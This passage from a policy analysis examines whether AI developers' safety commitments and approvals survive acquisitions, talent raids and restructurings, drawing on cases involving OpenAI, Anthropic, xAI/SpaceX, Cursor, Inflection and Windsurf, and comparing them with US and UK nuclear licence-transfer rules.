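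Bonta's claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, not breach of the memorandum. He can bring these claims directly against OpenAI Group, whereas a claim under the memorandum would have to go through the nonprofit. He also does not have to prove that the directors were thinking about money when they made a safety decision.

OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including the evaluator METR, would assess its models and safeguards. The conditions do not require these assessments, so a new owner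 could presumably end them.

Bonta had more leverage before the restructuring than after it. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that in September 2025 he and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board about chatbots and children, reminded it that the plan was "subject to review" and urged it to "amplify safety". OpenAI needed their consent at the time and negotiated for months. A year later, although the memorandum entitles his office to quarterly meetings and timely information, Bonta has had to use subpoenas. He complains that OpenAI answered them with little more than public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

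### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, describes working with another developer as a way to make AI safer. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter suggests that this would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

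The promise is meant to prevent a race in which nobody has time for precautions. Suppose two developers are each about three months from AGI, and each wants another two months for testing. Either one might skip the tests for fear that the other will finish first. If one stops and lends the other its engineers and computers, the remaining project would have time to run the tests. But it would then have no close rival to expose its mistakes, and the two groups of engineers might disagree about what counts as safe. A competition authority might also object to losing one of the few leading developers.

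OpenAI's directors would have to decide when a rival qualifies for the company's help, because the Charter doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to do so. An independent panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depend on it, but no such panel judges whether a rival is close to AGI or takes safety seriously. If the directors' decision counted as a safety issue, they could not refuse to help merely because it would cost shareholders money.

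It is also unclear how firmly the conditions bind OpenAI to this promise. Jennings lists OpenAI's use of the Charter's principles as a commitment. The Californian memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter and describes its principles as those the company will use. OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website, but Not For Private Gain found little public evidence of how the company now views the promise. The coalition also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, the promise could soon matter to any developer slightly ahead of OpenAI.

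The effect on safety approvals would depend on the form of the help. If OpenAI lent its engineers, it would keep its approvals, as in a licence-and-hire deal. If it handed over its models, the approvals would be treated as in an asset purchase, and the nonprofit might have to approve the transfer as a sale of material assets.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic confidentially filed a draft registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026. Its later filings divide control between an independent trust and the company's seven co-founders. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company will have five classes of shares.

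| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes directors who fill a majority of the board's seats |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
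| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires it |

(Anthropic's Class N shares have almost no votes, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares control its board.)

Anthropic plans for the trust to have five outside trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can replace directors until a majority of the board is willing to do so. Its position is similar to that of OpenAI's nonprofit, which appoints every director. The two boards' duties differ more. Anthropic's board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company affects, and its public benefit purpose. If a safer release would cost $2 billion in sales, Anthropic's directors can take that loss into account.

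The trust keeps its powers after the listing, but according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule it if employees support them. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This protects the trust from outside investors, who cannot overrule it alone, but not from the people it is supposed to check. The founders' share will eventually expire, and the employees' shares with it. thezvi expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but considers it better suited to general governance than to AI safety.

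Control can also shift among the founders without a sale. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share, with one vote for each founder who remains. A majority is four while all seven remain, but it would fall to three if three founders left before the share expired. A state filing that lists only owners might not show that change.

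A hostile takeover is close to impossible while the founders hold this share of the votes. If Orrin bought every Class A share, it would have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, but the founders could still outvote it. Buying Class N shares would not help, because they would generally convert into Class A shares and their votes would count towards the same 49.9%. A friendly merger is possible, but Delaware company law generally requires approval from both the board and the shareholders, so either the founders or the directors whom the trust elects could block it.

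If both agreed to it, the trust's powers might not survive. In a merger into Orrin, Anthropic and its Class T share would cease to exist, though Orrin could create a replacement share. In an asset purchase, the trust would still elect most of Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic would no longer own its models. The SEC reviews a company's disclosures to investors, not the quality of its safety arrangements. Jennings and Bonta would not have the legal basis they used to impose conditions on OpenAI, because Anthropic has no charitable parent for them to protect.

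## AI companies absorbed by a buyer or emptied of their staff

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, some AI developers have been absorbed by a larger company or have lost most of their staff to one. Their safety promises mostly stayed with the legal entities that made them, even when the staff who had carried out those promises had left.

### DeepMind's health unit and xAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's health unit made Streams, an app that warns hospital staff when a patient may have acute kidney injury. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google itself, and the move took until September 2019. The ultimate owner stayed the same, so a rule that applies only when the ultimate owner changes would not have covered the move. But British hospitals had signed their contracts with DeepMind, and Google needed new ones to take over the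 work, so each hospital trust could decide again whether it wanted the supplier. By contrast, if Tamarack moved its model to a sister company, officials in New York would only receive a new form.

SpaceX, the rocket maker, bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and growing trouble with regulators over sexualised images that Grok had spread. Elon Musk led both companies and stayed in charge of xAI, so on a strict definition the purchase was hardly a change of control. It may not have affected xAI's position under the states' revenue test either, because companies that share a controller already count as affiliates.

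By then xAI had been revising its safety framework for a year. The first draft, from February 2025, applied only to models not yet in development (xAI, 2025). The 20 August version covered malicious use and loss of control, and described thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" (xAI, 2025). On 30 December, days before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI updated the framework again and declared that it complied with that law (xAI, 2025).

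The framework remained in place after the purchase, and a version dated 30 June 2026 is still in the name of xAI (2026), not SpaceX. It uses terms from the EU's Code of Practice and sorts models' behaviour into three groups: how easily people can abuse a model, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities that have both harmful and legitimate uses, such as hacking.

Several of the people responsible for safety left xAI. Nolan (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February, and that another co-founder and at least six researchers had also recently left. Norman Mu, who had led the safety team when it produced the first official framework, left too. One former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder. In March, as another co-founder left, Musk said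 that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

Musk rejects the criticism, saying that safety is everyone's job at the company and that Tesla and SpaceX have no separate safety team either. A company can make every engineer responsible for safety, and a separate team with no power may achieve little. But without a separate team, outsiders find it harder to notice when the people who understand the risks have left.

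The purchase cannot explain all of these departures, since some of the researchers had probably left before it. But it made leaving easier. The Decoder reports that several former employees used money from the merger to start their own companies. Much of what a buyer pays for shares may go to senior staff, and a developer's approvals may depend on the same people.

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, grades AI companies, also moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. This is weak evidence about the merger's effect, because the scandal over sexualised images began before the merger and Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth would have pushed xAI down one place anyway.

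The purchase also left xAI's signature to the EU Code's safety and security chapter where it was. In September 2026 the European Commission still listed xAI as the signatory, and SpaceX was not on the list. (Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which plan to operate under one name, each have an entry of their own.)

SpaceX also treats the legal duties as its subsidiary's. As it prepared to go public in May 2026, it warned investors that xAI faced regulatory risk under the EU AI Act, California's law and New York's RAISE Act, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). It is less certain whether a penalty would affect only xAI. The Jerusalem Post reported in April that regulators might be able to bar either xAI alone or all of SpaceX from a market.

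| Promise or duty | Before the purchase | Afterwards | Who answers for it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | xAI's version of December 2025 | xAI's version of June 2026 | xAI, whose managers SpaceX can replace |
| EU Code, safety chapter | xAI had signed | xAI still listed in September 2026 | xAI; SpaceX has not signed |
| California's SB 53 | Applied to xAI from January 2026 | Still applies to xAI | xAI, and SpaceX if it trains a frontier model itself |
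| New York's disclosure statement | Not yet required | Required from January 2027 | xAI, which must name SpaceX as its owner |
| Leadership of safety work | Jimmy Ba | He left in February 2026 | xAI's managers; the state laws do not require a named person |

New York's form will reveal little about the people in charge. SpaceX is now publicly traded, so xAI's list of owners has to include Musk only if he beneficially owns at least half of the company.

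xAI may not stay separate from the rest of SpaceX. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* describes SpaceX as folding xAI's operations into a wider AI unit. If SpaceX dissolved the subsidiary, it would probably inherit xAI's legal duties, but it would be unclear who, if anyone, held the voluntary signature. If engineers from several subsidiaries trained the next Grok together, it might be unclear whose framework covered it, because a developer's framework has to cover only that developer's own frontier models.

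Accountants already have a procedure, called impairment testing, for checking whether an event such as the loss of key staff has reduced an asset's value. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that an investor group argued SpaceX might need to test xAI's assets this way after the departures and Musk's remark about rebuilding. The departures also weaken a safety approval as evidence, but neither California's nor New York's law requires anyone to reassess xAI's framework because of them.

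### Change-of-control clauses in compute and model contracts

Most AI developers also need the consent of private suppliers. A developer may rent computing power from a cloud company, and a firm that builds products on someone else's model needs continued access to it. A supplier can cut off a customer faster than most regulators can, and it can reserve the right to do so when the customer changes hands. These contracts are not strictly safety approvals, because suppliers are not public authorities or auditors.

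A change-of-control clause defines what counts as a change of control, what the supplier can do about it and how long it has to act. Suppose Tamarack rents 8,000 chips from a cloud company. Under the contract, control changes when anyone acquires more than half of Tamarack's votes. The supplier then has 30 days after receiving notice to cancel, and service continues for 90 days after cancellation. Orrin completes its purchase of Tamarack on 1 March, and Tamarack gives notice on 5 March. The cloud company must decide by 4 April. If it cancels that day, Tamarack loses access to the chips on 3 July. If it does nothing, this right to cancel expires and the contract continues under Orrin.

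The clause does not cover an asset purchase, because Tamarack's owners stay the same. The supplier has to rely instead on a separate clause that forbids Tamarack to assign the contract without consent. A licence-and-hire deal breaches neither clause, so the supplier would need a key-person clause, which lets it cancel if named individuals leave.

A careful buyer asks important suppliers to waive their rights before it signs. The suppliers can then question Orrin before the sale, but New York's AI office has no such opportunity. The suppliers will probably ask mostly about payment and competition, though one that could be blamed for misuse of its models also has reason to ask about safety.

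Cancelling a contract can also make a product less safe. If Tamarack lost its chips in July, it might have to stop monitoring its X-ray software or postpone tests on a new model, and the cloud company would not have to consider the effect on hospitals.

A developer's suppliers may also be its competitors. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, although the two sell rival models. Competition can affect supply even before a company changes hands. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models.

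### OpenAI's contract with Cursor

Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, let programmers choose among models from several developers. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock to gain a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August. OpenAI had supplied Cursor with models for almost four years, and Cursor now belonged to one of OpenAI's main competitors.

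OpenAI's custom contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and OpenAI used this right on 28 August. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed ending access on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed. Cursor could keep the existing models for those 76 days but would get no new ones, including Astra, which was about to be released.

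OpenAI based its decision on the buyer's record. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both businesses now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also said that more capable models gave it a "new level of accountability" for how customers used them. In its cancellation letter, OpenAI thus considered whether the new owner could be trusted with the technology, a test that New York's transfer rule does not include.

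OpenAI was hardly a neutral judge, though, because it competes with SpaceX and Musk had recently lost a lawsuit against it. The purchase had raised fears that Anthropic would also withdraw its models from Cursor, but of the two, only OpenAI announced a cutoff in August, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. Anthropic may have judged the risk differently, or been influenced by its dependence on SpaceX's data centres. A regulator that applied one test to every buyer would at least have had to explain why the same owner was acceptable in one case and not in the other.

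Cursor's customers had little say in OpenAI's decision to stop supplying models to the company after SpaceX acquired it. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express. He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, so most users would have noticed little. European rules on switching between cloud services did not help the rest, because they protect only customers who choose to leave a provider, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out.

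The cutoff would also have been incomplete. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by buying access directly from OpenAI at standard prices. The models' answers would still have appeared in software SpaceX owned, but under OpenAI's standard terms instead of a contract negotiated with SpaceX.

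OpenAI did not cut Cursor off in the end. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. The mention of outputs suggests one aim is to stop SpaceX from training its own models on them.

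The companies have not published the protections or the price, so outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gave its safety concerns. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its own stock-market listing, that SpaceX wanted to protect a $60 billion purchase, and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing power to OpenAI. If any of these guesses is right, OpenAI may have accepted weaker terms than a public authority would. The threat of a cutoff may also have made SpaceX accept conditions it would have refused in August.

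Between August and December, OpenAI let Cursor keep using its existing models but held back new ones while it negotiated with Cursor's new owner. A regulator could take a similar middle course with public approvals after Orrin buys Tamarack. Hospitals and customers would keep the products they already use, but Tamarack could not release a more capable model until officials had examined Orrin's plans. This would affect Orrin little if it intended to run Tamarack as before, and most if it had bought Tamarack to speed up releases.

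### Inflection and Windsurf

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and led its health work, later co-founded Inflection, a Californian company that trained language models and offered a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 he, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff left for Microsoft, which put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI products. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection kept its models, legal identity and some employees. It turned to selling AI services to businesses under a new chief executive, Sean White.

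In July 2023, before the deal, Inflection and six other developers, including Microsoft, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release. The staff who left for Microsoft therefore joined a company that had made the same commitments. Inflection's own commitments still applied, but few of the people who had been there when it made them remained.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a frontier safety policy, including Microsoft and xAI but not Inflection. A company that no longer trains frontier models has little use for such a policy, so Inflection's absence is not necessarily a failure. But a promise can stay on a public list for years after it stops matching what the company does, and readers may then credit the company with safety work that nobody there is doing.

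In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise" by taking on Inflection's team, with its know-how, and licensing the company's intellectual property. British merger law applies when enterprises come under common ownership or control. It defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so a buyer can acquire one without buying a company. The CMA then cleared the deal on competition grounds.

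The CMA looked at what had moved, not only at who owned the shares. State AI laws could cover licence-and-hire deals by defining a change of control in the same way. A competition authority can decide case by case when recruitment amounts to taking over a business, but an AI developer that has to know on closing day whether it must file a form would need a clearer rule.

OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software like Cursor, but the deal collapsed in July 2025. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers, and reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Three days later Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the business, including the product, the brand and most of the staff.

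Suppose Windsurf had held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate would have stayed with Windsurf when its leaders left for Google, so Google would not have acquired it by hiring them. Cognition would have gained control of it by buying the rest of the company, although it had been earned under managers Cognition had never employed. Within a week, the certifier would have had to consider both the leaders' departure and the change of owner.

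The loss of staff would have mattered less at Windsurf than at Inflection. A week later, an auditor could have found most of Windsurf's employees still following the old procedures, and might reasonably have left the certificate in place. At Inflection, an auditor would have found a much smaller company that was moving into another business.

### What happens to each kind of approval

Suppose Orrin hires Tamarack's chief executive, all twelve members of the safety team and 290 other employees, and takes a non-exclusive licence to the language model. Tamarack is left with 97 people.

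Tamarack's company-attached approvals stay with those 97 and can become an asset in themselves. If its shareholders sell what remains to a third company, the buyer gets a firm with a current certificate and state filing, but almost none of the people whose work supported them.

An approval attached to a product is harder to assign, because both companies now have the same model. The FDA's rule of one holder at a time would only partly help. If a similar approval for language models stayed with Tamarack, Orrin would be running an approved model without being responsible for the approval. If the approval covered both copies, it would soon cover two models that behave differently, since Orrin might fine-tune its copy while Tamarack left a known fault in its own.

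Person-attached approval, which bank regulators use for senior managers, would expose the loss of staff most directly. If New York required Tamarack to have an approved head of safety and she resigned to join Orrin, her approval for that post would end and Tamarack would have a visible vacancy. The state could let a deputy act for sixty days and stop new releases if nobody suitable had taken over by then. At Orrin she would need approval for her new post, but officials would already have her record and could use her earlier approval as evidence.

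This design has weaknesses too. If Orrin hired the other eleven members of the team but not their head, her approval would remain valid even though she had nobody to do the tests. The design would also give her considerable power over her employer, because her resignation could stop its releases. She might use that power to resist pressure from Orrin's managers or to bargain for a higher salary.

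A lawmaker could cover the rest of the team by counting departures. Tamarack might have to report whenever more than a third of the people who carry out its framework left within 90 days. Orrin's hiring of the whole team would trigger a report. But if four of the twelve left each quarter and Tamarack replaced them with beginners, the entire original team could be gone in nine months without a report. A second limit, such as half the team within a year, would require a report in that case.

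Employees are free to change jobs, and a rule like this should not punish a company for ordinary turnover. It would only require the company to explain who now does the work. The company that hires the team should also have to report, because it knows how many people it has hired and the original company may have no one left to file a report.

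## Nuclear licences: consent before control changes

If Tamarack ran a nuclear power station in the United States, Orrin could not buy the company without written consent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Inalienability of licenses*, bars anyone from disposing of a licence, "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control", until the NRC has obtained full information, found the transfer lawful and agreed in writing. The AI laws of New York, California and the EU give no official a comparable power over the sale of a developer.

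### What needs consent

A share purchase counts as a transfer even though the licence holder remains the same legal person. According to the NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers*, putting a new holding company above the licensee and selling the stake of a minority owner that has no part in running the plant also count as transfers. The rule covers involuntary transfers too, so a bankrupt operator's creditors cannot take over its licence without consent.

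A reactor operator must also apply for consent, and wait for it, before a transfer between two subsidiaries of the same group. New York's AI law requires only a new form after such a transfer.

The rule restricts licence-and-hire deals less. A company needs consent to dispose of its licence or any right under it, but an engineer who resigns transfers no such right. Orrin could hire a plant's whole engineering department without the NRC's consent, as long as it did not take control of the plant.

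### From application to order

*Transfer of licenses* (10 CFR 50.80), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the detailed procedure. The buyer must give its identity and its technical and financial qualifications in as much detail as an applicant for a first licence. It must also explain the deal and its purpose, and agree to limit access to Restricted Data, a class of nuclear secrets. The NRC can also ask for the current holder's written consent.

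Technical qualifications cover who will run the plant and how the buyer will train and supervise them. The buyer must also show that it can pay to operate the plant and eventually dismantle it. The NRC also checks that no foreign person would own, control or dominate the licensee. Holtec, an American nuclear company that has been through several of these reviews, explained in one application that two trusts own it and that one US citizen controls both. Some of its directors were foreign, so it added that its board only gives advice and cannot appoint or remove the officers in charge of a reactor.

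The NRC then publishes a notice, and members of the public can comment or ask for a hearing. Hearings are hard to get because an objector must have a personal stake in the outcome and identify a specific, supported dispute with the application on a point that the NRC has to decide.

To approve the transfer, the NRC must find that the buyer is qualified to hold the licence and that the transfer is otherwise lawful. It consents by issuing an order, which can include conditions, and amends the licence to name the new holder. Some evidence may not be due until shortly before the sale. Holtec sent the NRC documents including its agreements on running the site and on financial support four days before it took over one plant.

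Three transfers involving Holtec give an idea of how long all this takes.

| Transfer | Application | NRC approval | Ruling on hearing requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts, for dismantling | By February 2019 | August 2019 | November 2020 |
| Palisades, Michigan, for dismantling | 23 December 2020 | 13 December 2021 | 15 July 2022 |
| Palisades, for restart | 6 December 2023 | 24 July 2025 | 29 April 2025 |

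The restart was unusual. The NRC postponed its decisions to July 2025 because it needed more time to study the environmental effects of running the plant again. An ordinary transfer seems to take six months to a year.

The NRC must consent before a sale closes, but it may not hold a hearing until afterwards. At Pilgrim, the NRC's staff approved the transfer while a local group's request for a hearing was still pending, and the commissioners rejected the request 15 months later, according to Radwaste Solutions' *NRC passes on Pilgrim Watch's license petition* (2020). In the first Palisades case, Michigan's attorney general disputed whether Holtec could afford to dismantle the plant, and the commissioners granted her a hearing 17 days after the sale had closed. The hearing took place in February 2023, according to an NRC filing (2025), and the commissioners suspended the case in April 2025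 without deciding it. The NRC can rescind or modify an approval after a hearing, but undoing a completed sale is much harder than stopping a proposed one.

### Two transfers at Palisades

Palisades, a single-reactor plant on the shore of Lake Michigan, began commercial operation at the end of 1971 and is licensed until March 2031. Entergy, a power company that owned several reactors, decided in 2016 to close it because of market conditions. In 2020 Entergy agreed to sell the plant to Holtec, which makes equipment for storing spent fuel and dismantles closed plants. The sale could go ahead only after Entergy had permanently removed the fuel from the reactor.

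The NRC therefore examined Holtec as a company that would dismantle a reactor but never run one, and approved the transfer on that basis in December 2021. Radwaste Solutions' *NRC approves transfer of Palisades, Big Rock Point to Holtec for decommissioning* (2021) reported that Holtec intended to follow an accelerated schedule. Entergy shut the reactor down on 20 May 2022, certified in June that the shutdown was permanent, and completed the sale on 28 June.

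A week later, according to opponents of the project, Holtec applied for federal money to restart the reactor. It did not get that money, but it later obtained a federal loan guarantee and went ahead. The licence no longer allowed anyone to operate the reactor or put fuel in it, so Holtec had to ask for an exemption from the rule on permanent closure and for four licence amendments. It also asked to transfer operating authority from its dismantling subsidiary to a new subsidiary, Palisades Energy.

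Holtec owned both subsidiaries, and a third, Holtec Palisades, remained the plant's licensed owner, so ultimate control did not change. The NRC still spent more than 19 months on the transfer because the earlier consent did not address whether Holtec could run a reactor. An AI authority could likewise limit its consent to a purpose. If it let Orrin buy Tamarack on the understanding that Orrin would only maintain the X-ray software, Orrin would have to seek consent again before training a new frontier model.

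### Staff who stayed and staff whom Holtec had to find

Holtec's *Application for Order Consenting to Transfer of Control of License* (2023) had to show that Palisades Energy could run a plant that had lost most of its workforce. About 220 people, mostly former Entergy employees, still worked at the site, and the operating organisation would need about 550.

Holtec presented the 220 as evidence that it had kept the plant's institutional knowledge. It named the senior managers and attached their résumés. The site's vice-president, Mike Mlynarek, had worked at Palisades since 1988 and would stay in his post. The proposed chief nuclear officer, Richard Burroni, came from another plant but had spent four decades in the industry.

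For the other 330 or so, Holtec offered mostly plans. It submitted charts of every position that affected plant safety, based on Entergy's organisation before the shutdown, and described a programme of hiring, training and recertification. It promised to prove, before the transfer took effect, that the organisation had regained the staff numbers and qualifications an operating reactor requires. Holtec's *Operational Readiness Report* (2025) followed in July 2025, shortly before the transfer. NRC inspectors also assessed the plant's readiness themselves.

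Some of the missing expertise had never been at Palisades. Entergy had supplied some services to all its reactors from its head office, which Holtec did not buy, so Palisades Energy planned to do that work at the site or at Holtec's headquarters. A buyer of an AI developer could overlook a similar gap. If Tamarack had belonged to a larger group whose security team protected Tamarack's model weights, a list of Tamarack's own staff would leave out that team, whose work Orrin would have to replace.

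The order approving the transfer, in the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2025), found both companies qualified. The amended licence describes Holtec Palisades as financially qualified and Palisades Energy as financially and technically qualified. World Nuclear News' *Palisades re-enters operational status* reports that the plant returned to operational status in August 2025, which allowed it to receive fuel but left further requirements to meet before it could start up. The licence names the two companies but none of the managers whose careers the application described. Palisades Energy can replace those managers without another transfer if their successors meet the requirements for the posts.

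Later events at Palisades suggest how much a transfer review can miss. NRC inspectors who visited in July 2026 reported "possible concerns with the safety-conscious work environment", according to Nuclear News' *NRC allows alternate approach to removing tilted fuel assembly at Palisades*. The phrase refers to whether employees feel they can raise safety problems without being punished. The finding is tentative, and it doesn't prove that the NRC was wrong to approve the transfer. But the review could not have tested the habits of a workforce that Holtec had yet to hire. Inspectors found these possible concerns because they kept visiting after the NRC had given its consent, which no state official would do at Tamarack.

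Fuel loading began at the end of August 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Palisades* (2026), and by October Holtec had applied for another licence amendment after an incident during loading. The reactor had not restarted by then.

### Licences for the people at the controls

Holtec could not rebuild part of its workforce by hiring alone, because anyone who operates a US reactor's controls needs an individual reactor operator licence, and anyone who directs the operators needs a senior reactor operator licence. Candidates go through the plant's training programme, then take a written examination and an operating test. NRC examiners were at Palisades for these tests from 9 June to 8 July 2025 (NRC, 2025).

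These approvals are issued to individuals, and each is valid only for a particular plant. Jean Fleming, one of the managers Holtec named for Palisades Energy, had held a senior operator's licence for the Salem plant in New Jersey until 2017. That licence would not have let her direct the operators at Palisades, where the controls, equipment and emergency procedures are different. A licence lasts for up to six years and ends sooner if the operator leaves the company that runs the plant.

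This makes the operators an unattractive target for a licence-and-hire deal. Suppose Orrin ran its own reactor and hired every licensed operator from Tamarack's. Tamarack would have to shut its reactor down at once, because NRC rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. Orrin could not put the recruits at the controls until they had trained and passed the examination at its own plant.

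Orrin could do more damage, less visibly, by hiring away the engineers who study why equipment fails. Most of them need no individual licence, so their leaving wouldn't take any shift below its minimum number of licensed staff. California's self-driving rules have the same weakness.

### Finance, paperwork and motive

Critics could say that transfer reviews concentrate on money and written credentials, and the NRC's own account supports this. The NRC says a typical review "largely consists of" ensuring that the new licensee can meet the rules on financial qualifications and on funds for dismantling. At Palisades, Holtec had contracts to sell all the plant's electricity at fixed prices for the life of the licence. It also promised up to $75 million to cover fixed costs during a long outage, and held about $560 million in a dismantling fund, slightly more than the required minimum. Officials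 can check figures like these more easily than they can judge whether new managers will listen to bad news.

The NRC replies that there is usually little else to check, because ownership changes at the corporate level while the plant's staff, procedures and policies stay the same. It gave the same reason when it created a simpler hearing process for transfers. This is a fair answer on the day of the sale, because the operators keep their licences and the plant's technical limits still apply, but it is weaker for the following year, when a new owner may have cut the maintenance budget or replaced the managers. Where the workforce had changed, as at Palisades, the NRC did require evidence about it.

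The scope of the review also determines which objections count. Beyond Nuclear's *Petition to Intervene and Request for Adjudicatory Hearing* (2024), which the campaign group filed with two Michigan organisations, opposed the transfer to Palisades Energy. The three groups argued that Holtec had obtained the plant under false pretences, by promising to dismantle it while intending to restart it. They also argued that nobody had preserved the plant properly while it was closed.

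The commissioners rejected both arguments in a decision published in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*. They found that the groups were speculating from the timing of Holtec's change of plan alone, and that a later change did not make the original application false. The plant's condition was outside the scope of the case because it had no bearing on the new operator's technical or financial qualifications. The commissioners also held that a licence applicant's business motives and strategies are not material to the NRC's review.

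That last point would matter a great deal for AI. Orrin's reason for buying Tamarack may be the best available evidence of what it will do with the safety team, and a company that wants faster releases could still be rich and employ excellent researchers. There are good reasons to leave motive out, since officials are poor at judging it and a buyer can always give a respectable reason. An authority could instead require Orrin to state how many safety staff it plans to keep and who will decide on releases, and then hold it to those plans.

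### Britain's non-transferable licences and licence condition 36

Britain has a stricter rule. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a nuclear site licence cannot be transferred. Only a corporate body can hold one, and a company that takes over a site needs its own licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety regulator, assesses the company as a new applicant. It can bring the new licence into force just as the old one ends, so that the site always has a responsible operator.

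For an asset purchase, this leads to much the same examination as the American rule. If Orrin instead bought all the shares in a British licensee, the licensee would remain the same corporate body and keep its licence without a transfer. A ban on transfers therefore does not, by itself, require anyone to examine a new parent company.

Britain fills much of this gap by regulating the changes a new parent is likely to make. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to a site licence. Condition 36 requires the licensee to keep enough money and staff to operate safely, and to control any change to its organisation or resources that might affect safety. Specialists call such control management of organisational change, and reformers have proposed it for the American chemical industry too.

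The licensee first needs a record of the posts and skills that safe operation depends on, which the British industry calls a nuclear baseline. When managers propose a change, they classify it by how much harm it could do if planned or carried out badly, and justify it in writing before making it. The most significant proposals go to ONR, which can order the licensee to halt a change.

Suppose a similar duty applied to Tamarack, and Orrin's managers wanted to cut the safety team from twelve people to six. Tamarack would have to list what the twelve do and name who would do each task afterwards. The list might show that only two people know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that both are due to leave. Orrin would then have to keep one of them until a successor was trained, or explain to the regulator why it need not. The list might also show that three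 of the twelve duplicate work done elsewhere, and those cuts could then go ahead.

The closest AI equivalent is the EU AI Act's rule on intended changes to an approved quality management system, but that rule depends on what the written procedures contain. Licence condition 36 covers staff and structure directly, so the licensee can't avoid a review by keeping its procedures vague.

The condition is weak in places because the licensee reviews its own plans, and after a sale the people who write the justification work for the owner who wants the change. Its effectiveness depends largely on whether ONR's inspectors know the site well enough to question what they read. Resignations can also go unreviewed, as they can under the EU rule, although the licensee must still keep enough staff.

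### What depends on a fixed site

A consent rule for AI would have to cover providing a copy of a model's weights as well as transferring ownership. When an operator sells a reactor, the buyer gains exactly what the seller gives up, and inspectors know where to find it because it stays in place. Tamarack could sell copies of its model weights to three buyers in an afternoon and keep the original, leaving the same weights in several places at once.

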